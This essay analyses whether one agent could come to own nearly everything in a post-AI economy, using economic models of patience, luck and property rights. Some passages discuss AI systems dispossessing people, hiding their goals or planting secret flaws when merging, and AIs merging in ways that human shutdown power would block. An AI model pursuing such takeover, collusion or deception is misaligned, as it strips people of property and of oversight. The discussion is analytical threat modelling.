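Even a small wealth tax prevents complete condensation in the yard-sale model if the government shares out the proceeds equally. With 100 traders and a tax of 1 per cent per round, each trader receives 0.01 per cent of all wealth every round, so nobody can own everything. But if trades favour the rich, a weak tax may still leave an oligarch with a large share. According to *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016), this share depends on the ratio between redistribution and the advantage of being rich. If the advantage is twice as strong as the redistribution, the oligarch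 holds half of all wealth.

Ordinary trade can have a similar effect to a tax. *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy* (Bouchaud and Mézard, 2000) models people who earn random returns and spend a fraction of their wealth on what others produce. A rich person spends more than a poor one, so money flows from rich to poor. If everyone trades with everyone else, wealth never condenses, however volatile the returns are, although it can still be very unequal. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) restates this result.

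In a more realistic version, each person trades with only a few others, and a handful of people can come to own much of the wealth. In simulations where people had an average of four trading partners, this happened when they traded too little to offset the volatility of their investments. At the 10 per cent volatility that Bouchaud and Mézard consider reasonable, too little would mean spending less than roughly 0.3 per cent of their wealth a year.

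Owners in a post-singularity economy might well trade less than this. An owner whose AI can make its own robots, power plants and mines has little need to buy from others, especially if they are several light years away. But owners that specialised and depended on each other would keep passing wealth around, and luck would concentrate it much less.

### Can owners share their luck?

Diversification could prevent condensation without any tax. If the two investors in the 400-year example each swapped half of their business for half of the other's, both would own the same mixture and earn identical returns. They would still be equally rich after 400 years, however the businesses performed.

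Blume and Easley (2006) give a more general version of this result in *The Market Organism*. In a complete market, people can buy and sell claims on every possible outcome, so they can insure against anything. If two traders in such a market are equally patient and have the same beliefs, the ratio of their consumption stays within fixed limits for ever. In a post-singularity economy where everyone used equally good AI advisers and could buy shares in everything, luck wouldn't produce a single owner.

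The LessWrong post replies that owners who spread their investments won't earn the fastest returns. The luckiest owner who concentrates their investments will outgrow them, but the typical one won't. Volatility reduces typical compound growth by about half its square, so the wealth of an investor with a volatility of 20 per cent typically grows about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than that of a well-diversified investor with the same expected return. This gap is about the same as the difference in discount rates in the patience example.

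But the winner needn't be a typical investor. If a million investors each put everything into a single venture with a volatility of 20 per cent, the luckiest would probably stay ahead of a diversified investor for about 2,300 years. After 600 years, the luckiest would be roughly 100,000 times richer than the diversified investor. Irie (2024) observes that many of the richest Americans made their fortunes by investing in a single risky firm.

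Founders may keep such stakes because they want to retain control or believe that outsiders undervalue their company. Outside investors also often want founders to have a stake so that they work hard. That reason would disappear if AI managers didn't need incentives, but the others might remain. Owners with incompatible goals might also refuse to let rivals buy into their projects. The argument that luck produces one owner therefore depends on how much risk owners can't or won't share.

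### Why maximising expected profit usually leads to ruin

A strict profit maximiser would probably go bankrupt early, even though it might seem the most likely winner. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet any part of its wealth, each time with a 60 per cent chance of gaining the amount it staked and a 40 per cent chance of losing it.

Each unit staked gains 0.2 units on average, so an investor that wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything in every round. Over 20 rounds, its expected wealth rises 38-fold. But a single loss leaves it with nothing, and its chance of winning all 20 rounds is 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. The high average comes from that one case, in which its wealth grows about a million-fold.

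A growth-optimal investor, also called a Kelly investor, maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth instead. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth, each win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds, the logarithm of its wealth grows at an average rate per round of

g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

Long-run growth is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. If an investor stakes 20 per cent of its wealth each round, that wealth grows by about 2 per cent a round in the long run.

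| Part of wealth staked | Growth in expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | certain ruin |

An investor can therefore bet too much even when every bet is in its favour. If it stakes 40 per cent of its wealth on each bet, its expected wealth grows twice as fast as the growth-optimal investor's, but its actual wealth almost certainly shrinks towards zero in the long run.

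Staking everything can be rational for an agent with linear utility, because a one-in-27,000 chance of a million monuments is worth more to it than the near certainty of one or two. But such an agent will almost always lose everything. Most agents that survived for a long time would be those that had invested for growth, whatever they wanted the wealth for. The scenario's "profit-maximising" winner would therefore have to maximise its long-run growth rate rather than its expected profit.

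Reckless investors can still come out ahead if the betting ends early. Suppose a million investors stake all their wealth each round and another million stake 20 per cent of theirs, with everyone's bets independent. After 20 rounds, about 37 of the first group would have anything left, but on average they would own some 95 per cent of all the wealth. A few rounds later they would probably all be ruined too. But if the frontier ran out in round 20 and ended the betting, they would keep their share. A short, fast expansion therefore favours risk-takers much more than a long one does.

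Companies can also ruin themselves by paying out too much. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes work by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends, with later dividends discounted. Such a firm caps its reserve and pays anything above the cap to its owners, so a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust the reserve.

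### Which investors survive in a market

In a market, unlike a casino, the odds of a bet depend on what other investors do. If everyone expects a company to succeed, its shares are expensive, and even an investor who is right about it earns little. Economists who have studied which investors survive under these conditions reach different answers depending on what people can trade.

*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises a 1992 result by Blume and Easley about investors who all save in the same way. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which is the growth-optimal strategy, eventually own everything. An investor with accurate beliefs who takes too little or too much risk can lose everything to one with less accurate beliefs whose bets happen to be closer to the growth-optimal ones.

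Sandroni let investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy. In complete markets, if everyone is equally patient and some investors predict accurately, only the accurate ones survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to any allocation in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, which competition in complete markets produces. Survival then depends only on patience and beliefs, and attitudes to risk affect how investors bet but not who survives. Investors with wrong beliefs spend too much on claims that pay out in futures that don't happen, and over time their wealth passes to those who expected what did happen.

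In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index. For an investor with discount rate ρ who believes that each outcome has probability q when its true probability is p, the index is

s = −ρ − Σ p × ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. An investor whose index is lower than someone else's eventually vanishes.

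Suppose an event has an even chance of happening each year, but one investor thinks the chance is 60 per cent. The sum is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. This error harms the investor's survival as much as a discount rate 2 percentage points higher would. A very patient investor can therefore outlast better forecasters. If all owners had equally good AI forecasts, their beliefs would hardly differ, and their survival would depend mainly on patience.

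If several investors with different beliefs tie for the highest index, none of them dominates permanently. Those with the most extreme beliefs alternate between owning nearly everything and nearly nothing. Different beliefs can also persist when some investors partly follow the market's consensus, as in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*.

The survival index applies only to investors for whom each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before, which excludes agents with linear utility, and only when total resources stay within a fixed limit or grow slowly. In a fast-growing economy, attitudes to risk can matter again. Economists often describe them by a number γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for investors who are more averse to risk and tire of extra consumption sooner. With a steady return r and discount rate ρ, an investor's consumption grows at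 the rate (r − ρ)/γ. If the return is 20 per cent and two investors both discount at 1 per cent, consumption grows by 19 per cent a year for the one with γ = 1 but by only 9.5 per cent for the one with γ = 2. Although they are equally patient, the first saves more and soon owns nearly everything.

Incomplete markets can even favour people who are wrong. Blume and Easley describe a case in which over-optimistic investors push up the price of assets. Investors with accurate beliefs see that the assets are overpriced, so they save less and consume more. This is the best choice given their preferences, but the optimists keep saving and end up with all the wealth.

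## The case that several owners last, or merge by agreement

If owners differed in neither patience nor luck, their fortunes would not diverge, and the economy could keep as many owners as it started with. L Rudolf L comes close to this view in his essay on capital after AI has replaced human labour. He fears that society would stop changing and that the people who owned a lot at the transition would stay on top permanently.

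He starts with how people without money have overtaken people with it. With only the resources of a bicycle shop, the Wright brothers beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. Langley couldn't buy talent like theirs, because people who have it are rare, hard to recognise and often busy with their own projects. With AI, anyone who could pay for the computers could run a copy of the best researcher, so newcomers would lose their one advantage. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies without having to find founders.

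This explains why nobody new would join the rich, but not why the shares of those already rich would stay constant. Scott Alexander gives a reason in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his reply to the essay. He argues that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers and so would earn the same rate of return. Shares would then stop changing, perhaps after a final scramble in which AI company stock had made some people trillionaires.

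The frozen-shares view follows from the share formula for owners with logarithmic utility. If everyone has the same rate of return and the same discount rate, all fortunes grow equally fast. The owners must also diversify, since otherwise luck would make some fortunes grow faster than others.

### Alexander's objections

Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that shares would freeze. Two of them, that AI might kill everyone or make property meaningless, concern whether there would be any owners. The other six are more relevant to how many owners would last.

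Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would step in. Voters who reject wealth taxes today might accept them if the very rich were immortal and no longer worked. He says that taxes that pushed the return on private fortunes below the economy's growth rate would eventually make everyone equal. In an economy without wages, equality would also depend on what the government did with the revenue. If it reinvested the money instead of sharing it out, it would become the largest owner.

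Large families have broken up many fortunes in the past. A tycoon with four children, who each have four of their own, leaves every grandchild a sixteenth of the fortune. Artificial wombs and robot nannies might allow thousands of heirs, but Alexander doubts that this would matter much, because some plutocrats would keep their fortunes whole and grow richer relative to the rest. If nine of ten equal fortunes were each split equally between four heirs, the owner of the tenth would still have 10 per cent of all wealth, while each heir would have 2.5 per cent.

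Alexander also imagines a basic income of $50,000 a year at a time when investments grow 1,000-fold annually. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a less thrifty friend has only the next $50,000. Over centuries, people who were alive at the singularity would become vastly richer than those born later. He offers this as a reason to expect inequality of every kind, not just between plutocrats and everyone else. But the example also undermines the idea that shares of wealth would stay frozen, because the two friends had the same income and could earn the same return, yet one ended the year hundreds of times richer by saving.

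Alexander's remaining objections are that space has room for everyone, with some 400 billion stars in the galaxy for about 3,000 billionaires, and that there might be little left to buy. People living in virtual worlds could have almost anything they liked with some computing power. Prestige goods such as land on Earth would stay scarce, but he doesn't think this inequality would be very harmful. However, owners so easily satisfied would have little reason to keep investing. Shares stay fixed only among owners who save at the same rate, so any owner whose wants grew with the amount of matter available would gain share from them.

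### If everyone is willing to wait

AI systems might save at similar rates because they share a discount rate of zero. An agent that wants as many monuments as possible, and doesn't care when it gets them, has this discount rate. Zero is also an obvious choice for anyone designing a patient investor.

If ten such agents have linear utility, equal holdings and equal returns, each does best to keep investing as long as the return is above zero. All ten therefore stop at the same time, when investment no longer yields extra matter, and each holds a tenth of the total. The six-step scenario does not happen if every owner is perfectly patient, because nobody drops out early and leaves a last investor with the frontier to itself.

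Being slightly more patient than its rivals would not leave one owner with nearly everything. In the earlier example with linear utility, the return started at 20 per cent and halved every century, and the most patient owner, with a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, stopped investing in year 764. A rival with a discount rate of 0.2 per cent would stop in year 664. The most patient owner would then be the only investor for a century, but returns would be so low that its holding would grow by only about 16 per cent.

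More generally, let the return halve every H years, and let two owners with equal holdings have discount rates ρ₁ and ρ₂, where ρ₁ is the lower. The patient owner ends up with

e^((ρ₂ − ρ₁) × H / ln 2)

times as much as its rival. If H is 100 years, it needs a gap of about 3.2 percentage points to finish with 99 per cent of what the two own together. If the return falls ten times more slowly, a gap of about 0.3 points is enough, provided that the frontier lasts.

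Owners that don't mind waiting might still stop investing at different times if some were in more danger. A 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything still invested affects an owner's plans in much the same way as a 1 per cent discount rate. An agent in a safe part of the galaxy could therefore keep investing for longer than an equally patient one next to a hostile neighbour.

### Could an impatient owner hire a patient trustee?

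An impatient owner might foresee its own decline and hand its wealth to an AI trustee, with orders to invest as patiently as anyone else. This would benefit an owner that means to save but keeps giving in to temptation, or one that cares about distant descendants, but not one that places almost no value on the next century. At a return of 2 per cent, $100 left with the trustee for 100 years becomes about $724. If the owner's discount rate is 5 per cent, that sum is worth about $5.50 to it today, so it would rather spend the $100.

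Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, studies households that can pay to become more patient. They buy "patience capital", mainly through education, and it wears out unless they keep paying for it. A household in this model values its future using the discount rate it will have after the purchase. Hayashi assumes that consumption always has positive value, so a lower discount rate makes the same future worth more. He notes that if consumption could have negative value, a household might prefer to become more impatient. An owner that judged the purchase by its original discount rate would see much less reason to buy.

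Hayashi finds that the households divide into two classes. Those that start with enough wealth and patience buy more patience, save more and grow richer. The rest stop buying it, save less and eventually lose everything. A household settles at a point in between only if it starts with exactly the right combination of wealth and patience.

The upper class could keep several members. Hayashi assumes that no amount of spending can push a household's discount rate below a certain floor. If the floor were the same for everyone, upper-class households would grow more alike in patience, and their shares could stabilise. An AI trustee might also cost much less than an education, and its instructions could last without renewal, so small owners could afford one too. Widespread use of trustees would then roughly freeze owners' shares.

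But the trust would have to bind its founder. If the founder could sell the right to the trust's future payouts, it could still consume everything at once, and the buyer would probably be a more patient owner. Even a binding trust wouldn't do much to satisfy the founder's impatient wants. In Christiano's terms, a patient value would have taken control of the resources, although their legal owner would be the same.

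### Models in which several owners keep capital

Economists have found many exceptions to the Ramsey conjecture. It rests on the fact that an owner's wealth stays constant only when the return equals the owner's discount rate, and a single return can't equal several different discount rates. Each exception removes this obstacle differently, but several rely on wages, which a post-singularity economy wouldn't pay.

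#### A taste for wealth

Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, adds one assumption to Becker's economy, that people enjoy owning wealth as well as spending it. Economists have called this the "capitalist spirit", and some treat it as a stand-in for the desire for status. This enjoyment gives an impatient owner a reason to keep some capital even when the return is below the owner's discount rate.

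Let satisfaction be ln c + θ ln W, where c is consumption, W is wealth and θ is the strength of the taste for wealth. In a stationary economy, an owner stops saving or selling when

ρ = r + θc/W.

The last term is the pleasure of owning one more unit, measured in consumption. It is large when W is small, so nobody sells everything. With a return of 2 per cent and θ = 0.1, the wealth of an owner with a discount rate of 3 per cent settles at 12.5 years' wages, and that of an owner with a discount rate of 5 per cent at about 3.6. Suen fitted a version of the model to the United States, and it produced many people with little wealth and a few who were extremely rich. A stronger taste for wealth made the distribution more equal.

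A miser, an agent that wants wealth for its own sake, can't end up with everything if everybody else has a little of the same taste, because then nobody sells out. This is ironic, since the miser seems more likely than anyone to end up owning it all.

However, the result does not hold without wages. An owner that lives entirely off its capital might consume a fraction x of its wealth each year.

1. Its wealth at time t is W × e^((r−x)t), and its consumption is x times that.
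2. Its satisfaction at time t is therefore ln x + (1 + θ) × (ln W + (r − x)t).
3. Discounting this at the rate ρ and adding it up over all future dates gives (ln x)/ρ + (1 + θ) × (ln W/ρ + (r − x)/ρ²).
4. This total is highest when x = ρ/(1 + θ).

The owner behaves exactly as if it had no taste for wealth and a lower discount rate, ρ/(1 + θ). With θ = 1, an owner that discounts at 4 per cent saves like an ordinary owner that discounts at 2 per cent. Fortunes still grow apart, and the owner with the lowest adjusted rate wins. That could be an owner with a strong taste for wealth rather than the most patient one.

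#### Patience that changes with wealth

Several owners can also last if getting richer makes them less patient. Suppose one owner's discount rate is 1 per cent plus 0.01 percentage points for every unit it consumes a year, and another's is 2 per cent plus the same amount per unit. At a return of 3 per cent, the first is content to consume 200 units a year and the second 100. Neither wants to save more or less, so both keep their capital. Hayashi describes a similar effect of habit, in which people who get used to high consumption become less patient, spend more now, and have less to spend later.

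If wealth makes owners more patient, the effect reverses, and any lead tends to grow. Hayashi regards this as the more natural reading of the evidence, since richer people tend to be more patient, although researchers haven't settled whether wealth causes the patience or results from it. An AI system might show neither effect, because its designers could give it a fixed discount rate and would have little reason to make it more impatient as it grew richer.

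#### Newcomers and heirs

Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy in which new households keep arriving with no wealth. They find that, depending on the economy's circumstances, either the most patient households end up owning all the capital or less patient ones keep some too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

Newcomers reduce the amount of capital per person. To maintain it, the most patient households have to keep growing richer, and they do so only if the return on capital stays above their discount rate. That return can be high enough for somewhat less patient households to save as well. But newcomers save out of wages, and without wages they would never own anything unless someone gave them an income, as Alexander's basic income could.

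Death can have a similar effect. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), some owners die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. A patient founder may have a spendthrift heir, so no group of owners stays ahead for ever. This wouldn't restrain an owner that never died or could choose its successor's values.

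#### Progressive taxes

A tax whose rate rises with income gives rich owners a lower after-tax return than poor ones. *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model* (Sorger, 2002) shows that all households can then keep capital indefinitely, and that there are infinitely many stable divisions of it. For example, if capital earns 5 per cent before tax, an owner with a discount rate of 1 per cent stops saving once the tax on further income reaches 80 per cent, because its after-tax return is then only 1 per cent. An owner with a discount rate of 3 per cent stops once that tax reaches 40 per cent.

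This exception could survive full automation because it doesn't depend on wages, but it requires a government that can still tax the richest owner.

#### Owners who know that they move prices

Sorger also drops the assumption that nobody can influence prices, and examines households that know their own saving lowers the return on capital. A large owner then has a reason to stop saving early, much as a monopolist limits output, because one more machine would reduce what it earns on all its existing machines. The resulting higher return can be enough for less patient owners to keep some capital.

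In *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model*, Pichler and Sorger (2006) calculated the effect for an economy with two households, each reacting to what both currently own.

| Discount rates | Capital if both ignore their influence on prices | Capital if both take it into account |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% and 8.7% | 10.41 and 0 | 5.62 and 4.08 |
| 6.4% and 9.9% | 12.09 and 0 | 7.16 and 2.58 |
| 5.3% and 11.1% | 14.21 and 0 | 8.69 and about 1.1 |

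In the middle case, the patient household owns about 74 per cent of the capital instead of all of it. Its share is about 71 per cent if both households fix their plans in advance rather than react to each other. Small differences in patience also no longer have drastic effects, and households with almost identical discount rates have almost identical holdings.

Wages can also give a household a reason to keep capital. In the version where households fix their plans in advance, the return in the middle case is about 8.1 per cent, below the impatient household's discount rate of 9.9 per cent. That household still keeps capital because it knows that more machines will raise its own wage. If machines did all the work and materials were plentiful, one more machine would not raise anyone's wage and would hardly lower the return on the others, so a large owner would have no reason to limit its investment.

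The return would fall again once matter became scarce, and two large owners might then prefer to expand slowly. But while some matter was still unclaimed, an owner that expanded slowly would risk losing it to its rival. Knowing its own size could therefore make an owner expand faster.

### Merging instead of competing

Owners might also stop competing by becoming one agent. Dai (2008) points out in *trade or merge?* that companies that want to cooperate can do either. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but leaves more room for managers to pursue their own interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, because two of them could build a new AI to serve both their goals.

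*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* similarly predicts that AI systems could coordinate far more easily than people by combining their utility functions, which assign a number to how much an agent wants each outcome. This goes further than a company merger, which pools property but leaves the shareholders with separate goals.

#### A bargain between an early and a late consumer

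Two agents that want to consume matter at different times have a reason to trade. Suppose each owns 50 tonnes of matter nearby and 50 tonnes so far away that it takes a century to reach. Nearby matter doubles over the century if its owner invests it. Both agents have linear utility, but the early consumer discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and the late consumer doesn't discount it.

1. Without a deal, the early consumer uses its nearby matter at once. A distant tonne is worth only 0.0076 nearby tonnes to it, so everything it owns is worth about 50.4.
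2. The late consumer invests its nearby matter and ends up with 100 tonnes from that, plus 50 distant tonnes, which makes 150.
3. The early consumer would give up its distant matter for anything over 0.4 nearby tonnes. The late consumer would pay up to 25, since 25 nearby tonnes would have become 50.
4. Any price in between benefits both. A standard rule from the mathematician John Nash picks the price at which the two gains, multiplied together, are largest. Here that is about 12.7 tonnes.

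| | Early consumer | Late consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deal | 50.4 | 150 |
| With the deal | 62.7 | 174.6 |

The two agents could do this through an ordinary swap. If they merged, a joint agent would control all 200 tonnes from the start, use 62.7 of the nearby tonnes for the early goal and invest the rest.

The founders would need to choose the joint agent's instructions carefully. If it simply maximised a weighted sum of the two amounts, it would give all the nearby matter to the early goal if that goal's weight was above two thirds, and none if it was below. The founders could instead promise each goal a fixed amount, or make each extra tonne count for less. For example, if the agent maximised a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, a weight of about 0.42 on the early goal would produce the division in the table.

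#### What a merger requires

Before merging, each side has to know the other's real goals. An agent could pretend to want less than it does, or hide a goal that would take effect once the other side had given up its resources. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, but developers today can't reliably read a system's goals from its code, and a system that wanted to cheat would have reason to make this harder. The two sides could reduce the risk by building the new agent together, where both could watch, and transferring their resources to it in small steps.

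The agreement also has to last. In the swap, the early consumer gets its matter at once and the late consumer waits a century for the distant tonnes. By then the early consumer may have nothing left to take as compensation if it breaks the agreement. A joint agent solves this problem only if nobody, including the agent itself, can change its goals later.

The parties then have to agree on the weights. Any price between 0.4 and 25 tonnes would have left both of them better off, so each could hold out for more, and either could threaten to do damage to get its way. Even so, rivals that expect to fight have a strong reason to settle. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and one side has a 60 per cent chance of taking what is left, the two can expect 48 and 32 per cent of the original total. Both would prefer a merger that gave them 60 and 40. But if they disagree about the odds, a side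 that thinks its chance of winning is much better than 60 per cent might fight anyway.

Human control could also be an obstacle to merging. An AI system that allows people to shut it down or change its goals can't promise that a joint agent's goals will never change, unless those people give up that power. An AI that manages someone else's wealth would need the owner's consent before merging.

#### One agent with several goals

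Owners could merge into a singleton without any of them outlasting or outgrowing the others. If every owner could instead carry on alone and keep its frozen share, each would probably insist on enough weight in the merged agent's goals to get at least that much. An owner of 1 per cent would then still have about 1 per cent of the matter devoted to its goals, but it would no longer own anything separately.

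Differences in patience would still affect the joint agent's later spending. For example, two owners might have equal fortunes, logarithmic utility, and discount rates of 5 and 1 per cent. If they merge on terms that give each what it could have had alone, the impatient owner's goals receive 83 per cent of the joint agent's spending at first, about 8 per cent after a century and 0.2 per cent after two centuries. The impatient owner accepts this because it wanted to consume early. Hayashi makes the same point about competitive markets, where the impatient lose their wealth through trades that were efficient when they made them.

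A merged agent could therefore end up using nearly all the remaining matter for its most patient founder's goals, much as the six-step scenario predicts. If the founders were equally patient, their goals would keep their shares. The agent would then have to divide its matter between monuments, happy beings and whatever else the founders had wanted, or find uses that served several goals at once.

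## The case that property rights fail first

The arguments so far mostly assume that owners can keep what they own. In the patience example, the most patient owner needs 242 years to reach half of all wealth and 484 years to reach 99 per cent. In the example with linear utility, the last owner invests for 764 years. If law or ownership breaks down before then, there won't be enough time for patience to concentrate wealth in this way.

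### Hidden assumptions

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Trammell and Patel's reasoning that the most patient investors would end up with nearly everything. Given their premises, he says, this is "basic math". He objects to the premises, several of which he thinks they leave unstated:

- the universe goes on supporting human life;
- people, rather than AI systems, go on holding most capital;
- people still control their decisions and invest sensibly, although machines far outthink them;
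- everyone respects property claims for ever, however large the claims become.

He adds that governments must never redistribute much, while Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy works only if governments can still tax the very rich.

The single-controller scenario needs fewer of these assumptions than Trammell and Patel's argument does. Its last owner could be an AI system, so people don't need to survive, hold capital or invest well. But it depends heavily on the final assumption, because it ends with one agent claiming nearly all matter.

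Mowshowitz also asks whether AI systems could own property. They would find it hard to do business if they couldn't. If they could, the best returns would go to the systems that had been told to seek them, and those systems would end up with the capital even without theft. He expects that they would then agree among themselves to respect each other's holdings but take whatever people still owned, as has often happened to groups that were rich but powerless.

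He collects similar remarks from others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, doubts that a superintelligent AI would care about rights assigned by human courts. He compares relying on them to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says that ownership has not historically survived changes of this size. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit mocks people who stop believing that their labour will always be valuable, but then decide that their shares in AI companies will buy them galaxies.

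Distance makes such large claims even harder to enforce. Mowshowitz asks in what sense anyone could own a galaxy, or tax one. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so an owner on Earth would wait about five million years for a reply to an order. The owner would have to rely on machines sent there long before, which might have developed their own goals by then. One reader of his post suggested that machines could inspect each other to prevent this. Even so, owning Andromeda would mean little more than having sent machines that still pursued the owner's goals.

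### How the aristocracy lost its position

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owners can also lose their position while the law still protects them. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned nearly all capital and controlled politics. They seemed well placed to profit from the new factories, canals and railways, which needed enormous investment. But within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best, in many countries peacefully.

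Aristocrats' capital was mostly land, whose yield varied little. Factories earned much more and could expand much faster, so industrialists who started with far less overtook the landowners. An aristocrat who wanted a share of every new industry would have struggled to buy it, because most of the growth came from new firms, and many founders began with a small loan and paid for each expansion out of profits. Investors have the same difficulty now, since no fund can buy a stake in every start-up.

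Landowners also knew too little to charge industrialists the full value of a site. They could predict a harvest, so they could set a farmer's rent high enough to take almost everything beyond the farmer's needs. Only the industrialist knew what a factory on the same field would earn, and a landowner who asked too much would lose the business to a neighbour. Millidge expects that, for similar reasons, independent AI agents will keep part of what they produce and build up their own capital.

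Small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share of all capital to newcomers in each round of investment, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that incumbents probably keep less than half of the value created in each round, in which case seven rounds would leave them with under 1 per cent of their original share. Faster growth would mean more rounds per century. He adds that managers usually know much more about a business than its shareholders do, so owners might lose control well before they lost their shares.

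This is a good reason to doubt that today's rich would stay on top, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone else would end up with everything. Newcomers can overtake incumbents only while new kinds of capital keep appearing. If technology eventually stopped improving, an AI owner that ran its own machines would not miss out on new industries or be misled by hired managers. It would mostly stop losing wealth in these ways, and patience or luck could begin to concentrate wealth from whatever distribution existed by then.

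### Why powerful agents might respect property

Yudkowsky is right that a legal title has no force of its own, but this is already true today. A pensioner with shares in an oil company couldn't defend its refineries herself. Police and courts do it for her, and most people who could overpower her have reasons to leave those institutions alone. AI systems might have such reasons too.

The LessWrong writer Roko argues that firm property rights are an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by violating them while the others respect them. He says this requires agents to be unsure who will be powerful later, and either to dislike risk or to gain from investment, trade and specialisation. A group that robbed another would set a precedent that others could use against it. Roko imagines a cat food company that stops making cat food and tries to conquer the world. Its competitors would take its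 customers, and governments that specialise in preventing coups would probably defeat it.

A critic replied that retired people are safe for reasons that wouldn't protect people from AI systems. Young workers expect to grow old, they care about their parents, and they would struggle to organise a mass robbery. Only the last reason might restrain AI systems, and very intelligent ones might organise quickly. They could also avoid violence by voting for a tax on land, or on atoms, that people couldn't afford.

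Guive Assadi develops the argument from precedent further in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska has private and state property worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 American states could take it by changing the constitution or by winning a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. His historical example is War Communism, the period from 1918 to 1921 when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized crops and abolished private trade. The economy did so badly that Lenin soon retreated from these policies.

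The example applies only partly, since Russia was also fighting a civil war, and robots wouldn't stop working in despair as farmers might. However, the AI systems directing those robots would have less reason to build anything a rival could seize, and might have the robots guard property instead.

Assadi's argument doesn't require the weak to be useful, whereas Salib and Goldstein's argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies more on trade. They argue that, by default, people and AI systems would each do best to disempower the other. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could profit from many small exchanges and would have something to lose from a fight. Assadi points out that this proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour, which they wouldn't in a post-singularity economy.

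A precedent also matters only while several agents remain to learn from it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AI systems might fuse or build a joint successor instead of maintaining property rights. Assadi doubts they could coordinate so well, for much the same reasons that merging is difficult. Even if they built the successor together, one of them might plant secret flaws in it.

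### Who would be robbed next?

The fear of being dispossessed next protects some owners but exposes others. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies a society in which any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else and divide up their resources. The winners can then turn on each other, and nobody can make a binding promise not to.

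Suppose three owners have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could rob the third, but the stronger of the two would then rob the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join, so all three are safe.

A fourth owner with a power of 10 would be stronger than any two of the others together, so any owner that helped it rob another would be robbed later. The other three have a combined power of 12 and are safe with each other, so they would eliminate the fourth. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the most powerful member will be excluded unless it can win alone or is weak enough to belong to a smaller stable group.

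If four owners have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest rob the weakest. They can do so safely because any two of them together are stronger than the third. Roko's argument therefore doesn't hold for every group of owners. The precedent set by a robbery deters robbers only if it puts them in danger, and some groups can rob an outsider safely.

The model ignores losses from fighting and treats power as fixed, whereas in the scenario the leader's power would keep growing. If power follows wealth and the leader gains on the others by 1.9 per cent a year, as in the patience example, a leader with 10 units of power would match rivals with a combined 12 in about ten years. The rivals would have to notice the danger and act together before then.

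A leader that foresaw this might stop growing or conceal some of its wealth. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a powerful member might give up weapons so that others would accept it. All these responses would slow the concentration of ownership, or at least the part that others can see.

### When one owner outweighs all the others

The argument from precedent fails once one owner is stronger than all the others combined, because the others can no longer retaliate in kind. Assadi concedes that an agent with no equals would have no practical reason to respect anyone's property.

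*Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2001) analyses a game in which wealth is the only source of power, and any group with more than half of it can take the rest. No group can overturn the distribution if one player owns everything or two players own exactly half each. A weaker kind of stability allows more owners, such as four with a quarter each. Three of them could rob the fourth, but two of those three could then rob the other one, so each has reason to refuse. An owner with 51 per cent can take the rest without partners and so does not face this risk.

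*Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025) reaches a similar result for countries that are all hostile to each other. If one country has more power than all the others combined, only that country is secure. If none does, all of them can end up in a precarious balance.

Roko's condition, that agents must be unsure who will be powerful later, also becomes harder to meet. In the patience example, anyone can calculate that the leader's share will keep rising, so the leader has little fear of future weakness. Its share takes another 242 years to grow from 50 to 99 per cent, and throughout that time the other owners would keep their property only if the leader let them.

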